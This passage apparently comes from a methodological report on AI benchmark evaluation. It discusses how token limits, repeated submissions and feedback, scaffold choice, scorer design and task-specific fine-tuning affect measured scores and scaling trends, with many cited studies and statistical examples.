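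The scores are not comparable with published ones, because the study used subsets of most benchmarks and allowed repeated answers. The 12 FrontierMath problems are public, so some of them may be in newer models' training data.

### Has the curve levelled off?

If a curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth from the last doubling of the budget:

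growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 50% at 5 million tokens and 53% at 10 million, its growth is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The study counts a curve as level when growth is below 1 point per tenfold increase, so the last doubling must have added less than about 0.3 points.

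By this test, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier on FrontierMath, while most later models were still improving at 10 million tokens. A low limit on that benchmark would therefore understate the newer models' ability more. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the hacking challenges. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

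A curve can level off because the model is stuck or because it has already done most of the task. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, apparently could not get further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

When there are few tasks, a single success can change the test's result. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five attempts at each, one late success adds 1.7 points, which is equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, far above the threshold. Even with 100 tasks, two late successes among 500 attempts are enough for a curve to count as rising. An evaluator should report how many attempts succeeded after the halfway point and check whether leaving out any one task changes the result.

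The rule against repeated answers can also flatten a curve by stopping runs before they reach the token limit. Without feedback, it ended 94% of attempts on FrontierMath and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam, while on TerminalBench 34% of attempts used up their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might produce further gains.

Reading the logs of failed runs helps show whether a higher limit would matter. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code. Seventeen were timeouts. The agent was cycling through failed fixes in 14 of those and waiting for a slow program in the other 3. More time would probably have rescued those 3 runs, but it's much less clear that it would have helped the 14.

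### Where the newer models' gains come from

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models can't, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or succeeds more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They count a task as reached if the model solves it in at least two attempts, and measure efficiency and reliability only on tasks the model reached.

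The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest to the newest model, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Chance of reaching a task (points) | Tokens needed per solved task | Success rate on reached tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | × 0.68 (not significant) | +60.5 |
| Hacking challenges | +48.8 | × 0.25 | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | × 0.67 | +14.6 |
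| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | × 1.07 (not significant) | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | × 0.51 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | × 0.81 | +10.2 |

Comparing token counts is awkward because newer models reach harder tasks, which may need more tokens. When the study kept only tasks that every model had reached, the savings remained on four benchmarks, but the ratio for the hacking challenges rose from 0.25 to 0.40. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for this check.

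Raising the token limit can narrow or widen the gap between older and newer models. If newer models only used fewer tokens on the same tasks, a low limit would favour them, and a higher one would let the older models catch up. If newer models can also complete tasks that take long runs, raising the limit widens the gap. The curves show which effect is stronger on each benchmark. Newer models tended to start succeeding at lower budgets on all six benchmarks. After that point, their scores also rose faster with extra tokens on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such pattern on the other three.

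For the hacking challenges, the rank correlation between release date and the rate of gain was 0.94 across ten models. For FrontierMath and TerminalBench, it was 0.60 with only six models. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The evidence that low limits flatten the trend is therefore good for cybersecurity but only suggestive for the other two benchmarks.

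*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found no consistent change over time in how fast scores rise with tokens. It groups published results by half-year and compares different models that used different numbers of tokens. Its slopes therefore mix the effect of tokens with other differences between the models, so they are weaker evidence than runs of the same model at several token limits.

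A cleaner comparison in the same work is between two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more. Each line has only three points, for low, medium and high reasoning effort, but the contrast suggests that a higher budget could steepen a compute curve on one benchmark and flatten it on another.

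### Submissions and feedback

A longer run often gives a model more chances to submit an answer, and some tests also give feedback on whether the answer was right. Extra attempts and feedback can each raise the score, so an evaluator who changes them along with the token limit can't attribute the gain to the extra tokens.

In the feedback condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct, or gave partial credit on HealthBench. In the other condition, they told it only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

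A model that can detect that its answer is wrong can discard it and keep searching. On a multiple-choice question, it could even try every option, so the study excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

Even the 9.3 points depend on checking every submission against the answer key. An attempt counts as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When the study scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often gave a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

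The appropriate score depends on how people will use the model. A programmer's tests can check each attempt automatically, and an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. Someone who asks an expert question usually can't check the answers this way, so a score measured with feedback overstates the help they would get.

The number of submissions allowed can also change the trend. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from repeated submission because they more often got the answer right the first time. Allowing more submissions may therefore narrow the gap between model generations, even on a benchmark where a higher token limit widens it. An evaluator who logs both the token count and the submission number can redraw the curve using first submissions only and see how much of the gain remains.

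The same total budget can also be split into several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to benefit less on all five benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. On open-ended tasks, though, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that recent agents improve quickly at first, then fall behind independent attempts as they use more tokens.

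### Choosing which budgets to match

Matching tokens shows what each model achieves with the same allowance. McFadyen and colleagues recommend it for tracking trends if the comparison covers a wide range of budgets. A single matched budget can mislead because curves cross. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on financial questions using either one direct call or a method that added planning and checking. At 1,000 tokens, the direct call scored 18% and the other method almost nothing, but by 1,500 tokens the other method scored higher. Models given equal tokens may also use different amounts of computation, because larger models usually do more arithmetic per token.

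**Matching money** shows what a buyer or an attacker could get from each model for the same amount, such as ten dollars. If an old model costs $10 per million tokens and a new one costs $2, the new model gets five times as many tokens. This is the right comparison for someone with a fixed budget, but it makes falling prices look like progress in ability. The result also depends on who runs the model. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that the same model can have very different costs in the cloud and on an organisation's own hardware.

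Comparing models at their plateaus shows what each can do when token use is hardly a constraint. This is the relevant comparison for a dangerous capability in the hands of a well-funded group. Brown proposes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers' safety frameworks account for such realistic high-budget use. Models may need very different budgets to level off, so the evaluator should report token counts along with the scores. If a model is still improving at the highest budget tested, its score is only a lower bound on its plateau.

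An analyst who ignores the inference budget can mistake the effect of extra tokens for the effect of extra training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP need 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reach with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the analysis states 1.4. The ratio is rough because the figures are averages over the best models in each group. But if evaluators had raised the token limit fourteenfold over a series of models, the effect on GPQA Diamond scores could look like that of a tenfold increase in training compute.

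Published results often give too little information to match inference budgets afterwards. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report scores on their seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token limit.

Re-running the models for a whole curve is expensive, even though a single attempt is affordable. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten models.

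AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a limit by the cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts cost $100 and produce 2 successes at a low limit, $400 and 20 successes at a medium limit, and $2,000 and 25 successes at a high limit. The cost per success is $50, $20 and $80, respectively. The medium limit is the best value for someone who wants tasks done, but it misses a fifth of the successes found at the high limit. If the missed successes belong mostly to the newest models, the medium limit also flattens the trend.

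Evaluators can save money on repeated attempts instead. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program, optstop, that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or is no longer changing. In AISI's tests on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. A design with only five attempts per task has fewer runs to cut.

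## Re-running the test with different scaffolds

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in the same simple scaffold, so their results can't show whether the trend would differ in another one. Testing that requires a crossed design like the one for prompts, but it is harder to set up because a scaffold controls much more than a prompt does. Two scaffolds may differ in all three of the procedures that *MedicalHarness* (2026) identifies: building the text the model sees, carrying out its actions and returning the results, and ending the run.

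### Crossing scaffolds with models

The design has six steps:

1. Choose models that span the horizontal axis and scaffolds that evaluators or customers really use, and record the exact version of each.
2. Run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks.
3. Give every combination the same tools, inference budget and scoring rule. If the scaffolds come with different tools, the result applies to the whole package and not to the control loop alone.
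4. Repeat the attempts with nothing changed.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.
6. Test whether the effect of the scaffold depends on the model.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let coding agents use the internet while repairing real software. In 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off network access, because a scaffold with a good web tool could otherwise have scored highest by looking up the fixes.

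Resampling whole tasks matters because repeated attempts at a task are not independent. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If three attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.7, then 258 attempts at 86 tasks carry about as much information as 108 independent ones. The analyst therefore draws 86 tasks at random, with replacement, and keeps every attempt at each drawn task, in every scaffold. The analyst repeats the draw a few thousand times, recalculates the difference between scaffolds each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

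For the last step, let p be a model's chance of solving a task. A regression for a scaling curve can then take the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = u + g + h·log C + c + d·log C

Here u is the task's easiness, C is training compute, and c and d are specific to each scaffold, with both set to zero for a reference scaffold. The analyst fits the equation with and without the d terms and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Many studies use the model's name in place of log C, which can show that scaffolds suit some models better than others, but that pattern may be unrelated to scale. The number of models also limits what the test can show about a slope, because thousands of attempts by five models still give only five points on the compute axis.

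As with prompts, this interaction matters more for a scaling curve than the scaffold's average effect does. A scaffold that adds 8 points to every model's score leaves the slope unchanged, as long as every model runs in it. Suppose another scaffold lowers the smallest model's score by 8 points and raises the largest model's by 8, and the largest model used a hundred times as much compute. That scaffold could have an average effect of zero and still steepen the curve by 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

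*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that which models benefit most from a more complex scaffold depends on the task. The study ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and in a full product, OpenCode. On repairs of reported software faults, OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models, which flattens a scaling curve. On more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, it mainly helped the stronger models, which steepens the curve.

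### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested each of five models with three scaffolds on GAIA's two easier levels. He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Planner-actor-rater has one role that plans, one that acts and one that checks the answer. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan before using any tools.

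The plan was for 6,255 runs, with three attempts at each of 139 questions, and 5,907 finished without an error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 86 Level 2 questions. Where a cell has two figures, the first counts runs hit by a software fault as failures and the second leaves them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 / 50.7 | 22.5 / 24.5 |
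| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus 4.7. For a scaling curve, the difference between Haiku and Opus matters more. It is 24 points with ReAct and 43 with planner-then-executor, or 58 if the faulty runs are excluded, because planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score and raised Opus's. Anthropic does not publish the models' training compute, so these differences between product tiers can't be converted to points per tenfold increase in compute.

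Starace's test found strong evidence that the scaffold's effect varies by model (p < 0.0001, with or without the faulty runs). The p-value is probably too small, because the regression treats a model's three attempts at a question in one scaffold as independent after adjusting for the question's overall difficulty. But his intervals for pairs of scaffolds, computed by resampling whole questions, support the same conclusion.

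He had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held within the Claude family on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The results may differ because Level 1 is too easy for the choice of scaffold to affect a strong model's score much. The results don't show that stronger models are more sensitive either, since GPT-5.5, the best model with ReAct on Level 2, had the smallest gap there.

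Other evidence on this question is mixed. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark study *Harness-Bench* (2026) found weaker models more sensitive to the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrowing isn't just a ceiling effect, because the odds of success with the best scaffold were about 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, but only 1.3 times for the newer ones. However, the survey lists fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which tends to make their range smaller.

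### What went wrong in the GAIA study

Starace reports the study's problems openly, and each suggests a check for the next evaluator.

ReAct kept its original web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus is between ReAct and planner-actor-rater, so it combines the effects of the loop and the tools. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only 1 to 4 points. But the interaction between model and scaffold remains in this stricter comparison. Planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 20 to 26 points for Haiku and lost to it by 11 points for Gemini, and neither interval includes zero.

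The software fault was also uneven across scaffolds. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read. The fault affected 43 and 53 of the 258 Opus runs on Level 2 in the two planning scaffolds, but none in ReAct. Counting these runs as failures makes the gap 14 points. Leaving them out makes it 28, but assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If every faulty run in planner-actor-rater had succeeded, the gap would be 31 points. The fault arose in runs long enough for the software to have trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation. The questions in those runs were probably harder than average, so 28 looks too high.

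The registered plan was to let the models reason before answering, but Starace turned reasoning off for all of them because costs in the pilot were unpredictable. The comparison is still fair, but its results may not apply when reasoning is on. A scaffold that asks for a written plan may help mainly because the model isn't otherwise reasoning first. Liu and Han saw a related effect with the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Turning its reasoning off lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by only 2 and 3 points in two other scaffolds.

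The main statistic, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, can never be negative, so noise alone makes it positive. Starace reports a gap of 5.8 points for GPT-5.5 on Level 2 and notes that its interval, 1.9 to 13.2, excludes zero. But the intervals for the differences between each pair of scaffolds all include zero. Judging by the widths of those intervals, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points on average. An evaluator should test each pair, or compare the observed gap with the gap between identical reruns.

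### Smaller differences in coding

Some readers doubt METR's results because they expect commercial coding products, which companies have worked on heavily, to do better than METR's own scaffolds. In a February 2026 note, METR compared its default scaffolds with two of these products by measuring Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

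METR resampled the data many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code gave the longer horizon for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Claude Code's score was still rising at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR worried that it might need more. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

METR also read runs in which a product did much worse than the default. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Other problems reflected how people normally use the products. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, even though no user was present.

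METR didn't test both models with every scaffold, because the default scaffold differed between them. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each product was compared with something close to METR's best scaffold for that model. The comparison also provides little evidence about a trend, since the two models come from different companies.

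*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, reached a similar result for success rates. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open coding scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% of them in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

Tokens per solved task differed far more. OpenCode used about 1.1 million with Qwen and 1.5 million with MiniMax, roughly 40 times as many as Goose. This gap may partly reflect how tokens were counted. Goose averaged only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is very little for an agent that has to resend its instructions and history every turn, so its count may leave out some of the repeated text. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose counts come from the same format, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

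There are two other reasons to be cautious about comparing the scaffolds. Goose and OpenHands had a limit of 40 turns, while OpenCode had none. The number of solved tasks also differs by one or two between the paper's tables in four of the six combinations, and the largest difference between scaffolds is only four tasks.

### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

METR's 50.7% is nearly an even split, but the share alone shows only the direction of the difference and how consistent it is. It would be close to 50% whether the two scaffolds were known to be within 5% of each other or either could plausibly be twice as good as the other. Similarly, the 14.5% for Codex fits a horizon 18% shorter than Triframe's with a standard error of a factor of 1.2, or one 35% shorter with a standard error of a factor of 1.5. To judge the size of the difference, a reader needs the interval for the ratio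 of the two horizons.

To support a claim that two scaffolds perform equally, the analyst decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and checks whether the whole interval lies within that margin. Vats and Golev's comparison of Goose with OpenCode on Qwen gives a difference of −2 points, with an interval from −12 to +8. This difference is not significant, but the true difference could still be a loss of 12 points. Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code with OpenCode on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gives −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to +1.4. This interval lies within the 5-point margin, so it is evidence that the two scaffolds perform almost equally with this model.

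Liu and Han could draw such narrow bounds because they ran seven models in three production scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. Most of their results come from SWE-bench Verified, where they separated the 45 hardest tasks from the other 447. On the hard set, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

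These rates show how much noise a single comparison contains. If a rerun changes a share f of n tasks, with gains and losses equally likely, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of

√(f / n)

With 13% of 45 tasks, this is about 5 points. With 7% of 445 tasks, a typical rate on the larger set, it is about 1.3 points. A single run can mislead even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the first run showed almost no gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

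In eight of the 12 pairwise comparisons on the larger set, the two scaffolds scored within 5 points of each other. Averaged over four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The larger gaps depended on the model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set.

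The Qwen result is large enough to distort a comparison between model generations. From Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate rose by 8.5 points in Claude Code and 7.8 in mini-SWE-agent, but by only 3.5 in OpenCode, less than half the gain in either of the other two.

A scaffold can change the slope even when its effect on each model is small. If the effect is within 5 points for each model, the scaffold could add 5 points at the top of the curve and subtract 5 at the bottom. Over two tenfold steps in compute, this would change the slope by 5 points per step. The analyst should therefore calculate the interval for the difference in slopes directly.

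### Why some effects are large and others small

METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han compared mature coding products or well-tested research scaffolds, which mostly let a capable model read files, run commands and see the results. Differences between such scaffolds may be small because they all provide these essentials. Starace's scaffolds differed more in structure, and ReAct also differed in how the model accessed the web.

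Large gaps can also come from a poor connection between the scaffold and the test. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap like this measures the evaluator's engineering and would shrink with more work on the connection.

Public leaderboards are likely to exaggerate the effect for a similar reason. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. The median range of scores within a model was 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold. But the scaffolds were not assigned at random, and teams that put more effort into a scaffold may also have tuned everything else more carefully.

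Averages hide some of the largest effects. Li and colleagues tested each of five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks, with one scored run per task. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a hard command-line test, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% in OpenHands and 30.2% in a lean scaffold called PI. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI. Claude therefore leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI. This 38-point swing is about three times its standard error, even without adjusting for both models having faced the same tasks. But it is one of the most striking of many possible comparisons, so a repeat would probably show a smaller swing.

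Judging by the logs, a scaffold may suit one model much better than another because models differ in how they issue commands. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block a run without returning an error for the model to correct. GPT-6 Astra usually avoids this by setting its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept issuing an editing command with a missing part. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. The rule would hardly affect a model that rarely makes this mistake.

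Liu and Han traced their Qwen result to a similar detail, although the evidence is less complete. When a response reached its length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at the limit, and all but one failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

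An evaluator can find out which parts of a scaffold affect the score by adding them one at a time. Hu and colleagues did this with mini-SWE-agent on a benchmark in which models write whole programs. File-handling tools and helpers specialised for the task raised scores most reliably, while compressing the history and adding general-purpose helpers could lower them. All the parts together raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2.

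An evaluator who combines several benchmarks into one curve needs to run at least some scaffolds on more than one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that when a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, an analyst can't separate its general effect from how well it suits that benchmark.

### Changing the scorer along with the scaffold

A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model hardly matters, and a scorer that checks the wrong thing can hide this. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found both problems in ComtradeBench, where a model must collect trade records from a simulated data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows.

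The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result automatically. The original scorer checked the format and the model's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. It gave an invented set of records the same score as the correct set, 0.987 out of 1. A simple program with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for the leading models on the published leaderboard.

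Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scorer separately. Their new scaffold leaves every decision to the model. Their new scorer calculates

F₁ = 2 × correct records / (submitted records + true records)

so a model that submits 80 records, 60 of them right, when there are 100 to find, gets 120 / 180, or 0.67. They ran seven models on one task, five times in each scaffold, and marked every run with both scorers. Every model got 0.987 from the original scorer and an F₁ of 1.000 when it ran in the original scaffold. The table gives the average scores in the new one.

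| Model | F₁ | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

All seven models submitted identical data in the original scaffold, so a scaling curve would be flat with either scorer. Repairing the scorer alone would not have revealed any differences between the models. In the new scaffold, the original scorer gave the models different scores, but some were wrong. Llama scored 0.523 with no correct records, and four models with perfect data scored between 0.768 and 0.948. An evaluator who repaired only the scaffold would have seen differences among those four that were unrelated to the accuracy of their data.

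A model may score zero in the new scaffold even if it handles the errors well, because it also has to write out the whole cleaned record set and may fail at that. In a related experiment where the scaffold did the writing, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. One task with five runs per model is also too little data to support a firm ranking, and four of the seven models share the top score.

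The original scorer's fault is specific to this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also tested the official scorer of τ-bench, which measures how agents handle customer requests, and it correctly rejected altered results. Changing only the scaffold on τ-bench moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran only 15 tasks per combination, once each, so they would expect noise almost that large.

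The same two-by-two comparison is cheap when an evaluator has saved the models' submissions, because only the change of scaffold requires new runs.

### A common scaffold or each model's best

Using the same scaffold for every model keeps one setting fixed along the curve, but that scaffold may still favour some models. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude would rank ahead of GPT on Terminal-Bench 4 if OpenHands were the common scaffold, and behind it if PI were. An old scaffold may also favour the older models its developers designed it for.

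Using each model's best scaffold avoids this problem and comes closer to what the model can achieve. But evaluators rarely put equal effort into finding each model's best scaffold. If they tune scaffolds only for the newest models, some of the apparent progress will come from the tuning. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model also risks optimising for the test. It considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of current ability.

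Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward, even without deliberate tuning. Suppose a model has the same true ability in four scaffolds, the test has 63 tasks, and reruns change 13% of the outcomes. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the best of the four will exceed the true value by about 3.3 points on average. A model tested in only one scaffold has no such bias in its score. METR chooses a scaffold on separate development tasks, which avoids this bias if those tasks resemble the test.

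Testing a model only in its developer's own scaffold can miss a better one. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. More expensive runs didn't always score higher either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94.

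A model's score in a common scaffold needs a different comparison from its score in a scaffold with features designed by its developer. For example, an older model might score 30% on a test in a common scaffold. A newer model might score 60% in the same scaffold and 95% in one with context-management features that its developer designed.

The newer model's 60% should be compared with the older model's 30%, a gain of 30 points. Someone who plotted 95% after 30% would show a gain of 65 points and credit all of it to the newer model. The 95% is a fair estimate of what the newer model can do on this test with its developer's support, and it should be compared with the score of another model that has equivalent support from its own developer. A forecaster would also need to know whether such support helps stronger models more, which testing one model in two scaffolds can't show.

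An evaluator with the budget should plot two curves, one using a common scaffold and one using the best scaffold for each model, chosen on separate tasks with equal effort for each model. If the slopes agree, the choice of scaffold matters little for the trend. If they differ, the evaluator can at least report how much of the growth depends on fitting the scaffold to the model. If the budget covers only one extra set of runs, testing the oldest and newest models with a second common scaffold gives the most information about the slope.

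Re-running the test can't remove an advantage a model gained in training. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. A common scaffold would favour a model whose developer trained with it, and the evaluator may have no way of knowing.

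## Giving every model the same training for the task

If a developer trained a model on material like the test, the model keeps that advantage whatever prompt, token limit or scaffold the evaluator uses. The evaluator can't undo that training, but can give every model the same training on such material before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 models, and the newer models' lead on two prominent benchmarks disappeared.

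A model that has trained on some of the test questions scores much higher on those than on the rest, while practice at the type of task raises scores on both groups by similar amounts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares the two by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 55.4% on one set of questions and 51.2% on another. After long fine-tuning on the exact questions in the first set, it scored 99.2% and 65.6%. After fine-tuning on clean data instead, it scored 60.4% and 59.0%.

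An evaluator who suspects contamination can write new questions of the same kind. This doesn't remove an advantage from practice, because practice helps with new questions too.

### Fifty-six models before and after

The 56 base models, which their developers had not yet trained to chat or follow instructions, range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested them all with the same software and number of worked examples, so the elicitation settings did not differ. They then fitted the onset curve introduced earlier, in which θ is the average lead of models trained after November 2023 over earlier models at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems.

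Next, they fine-tuned every model. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. After three passes through this data, the gap between newer and older models was 0.5 points on each benchmark and not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, and some went from guessing to scoring well above chance.

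Fine-tuning also changed how model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given compute. Qwen's developer had mixed instruction data into the main training run. No Pythia model did better than guessing, so scaling up Pythia seemed useless. After fine-tuning, the three families followed nearly the same trend. Individual models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking.

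The fine-tuning differed slightly between models. The standard learning rate made some newer models worse (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen 2 and two OLMo models), so the researchers used a lower rate for them. Using the standard rate throughout would have narrowed the gap between newer and older models by harming the newer ones. As a further check, the researchers gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU. The newer models moved from 0.5 points behind the older models to 0.5 points ahead, but the difference was still not significant.

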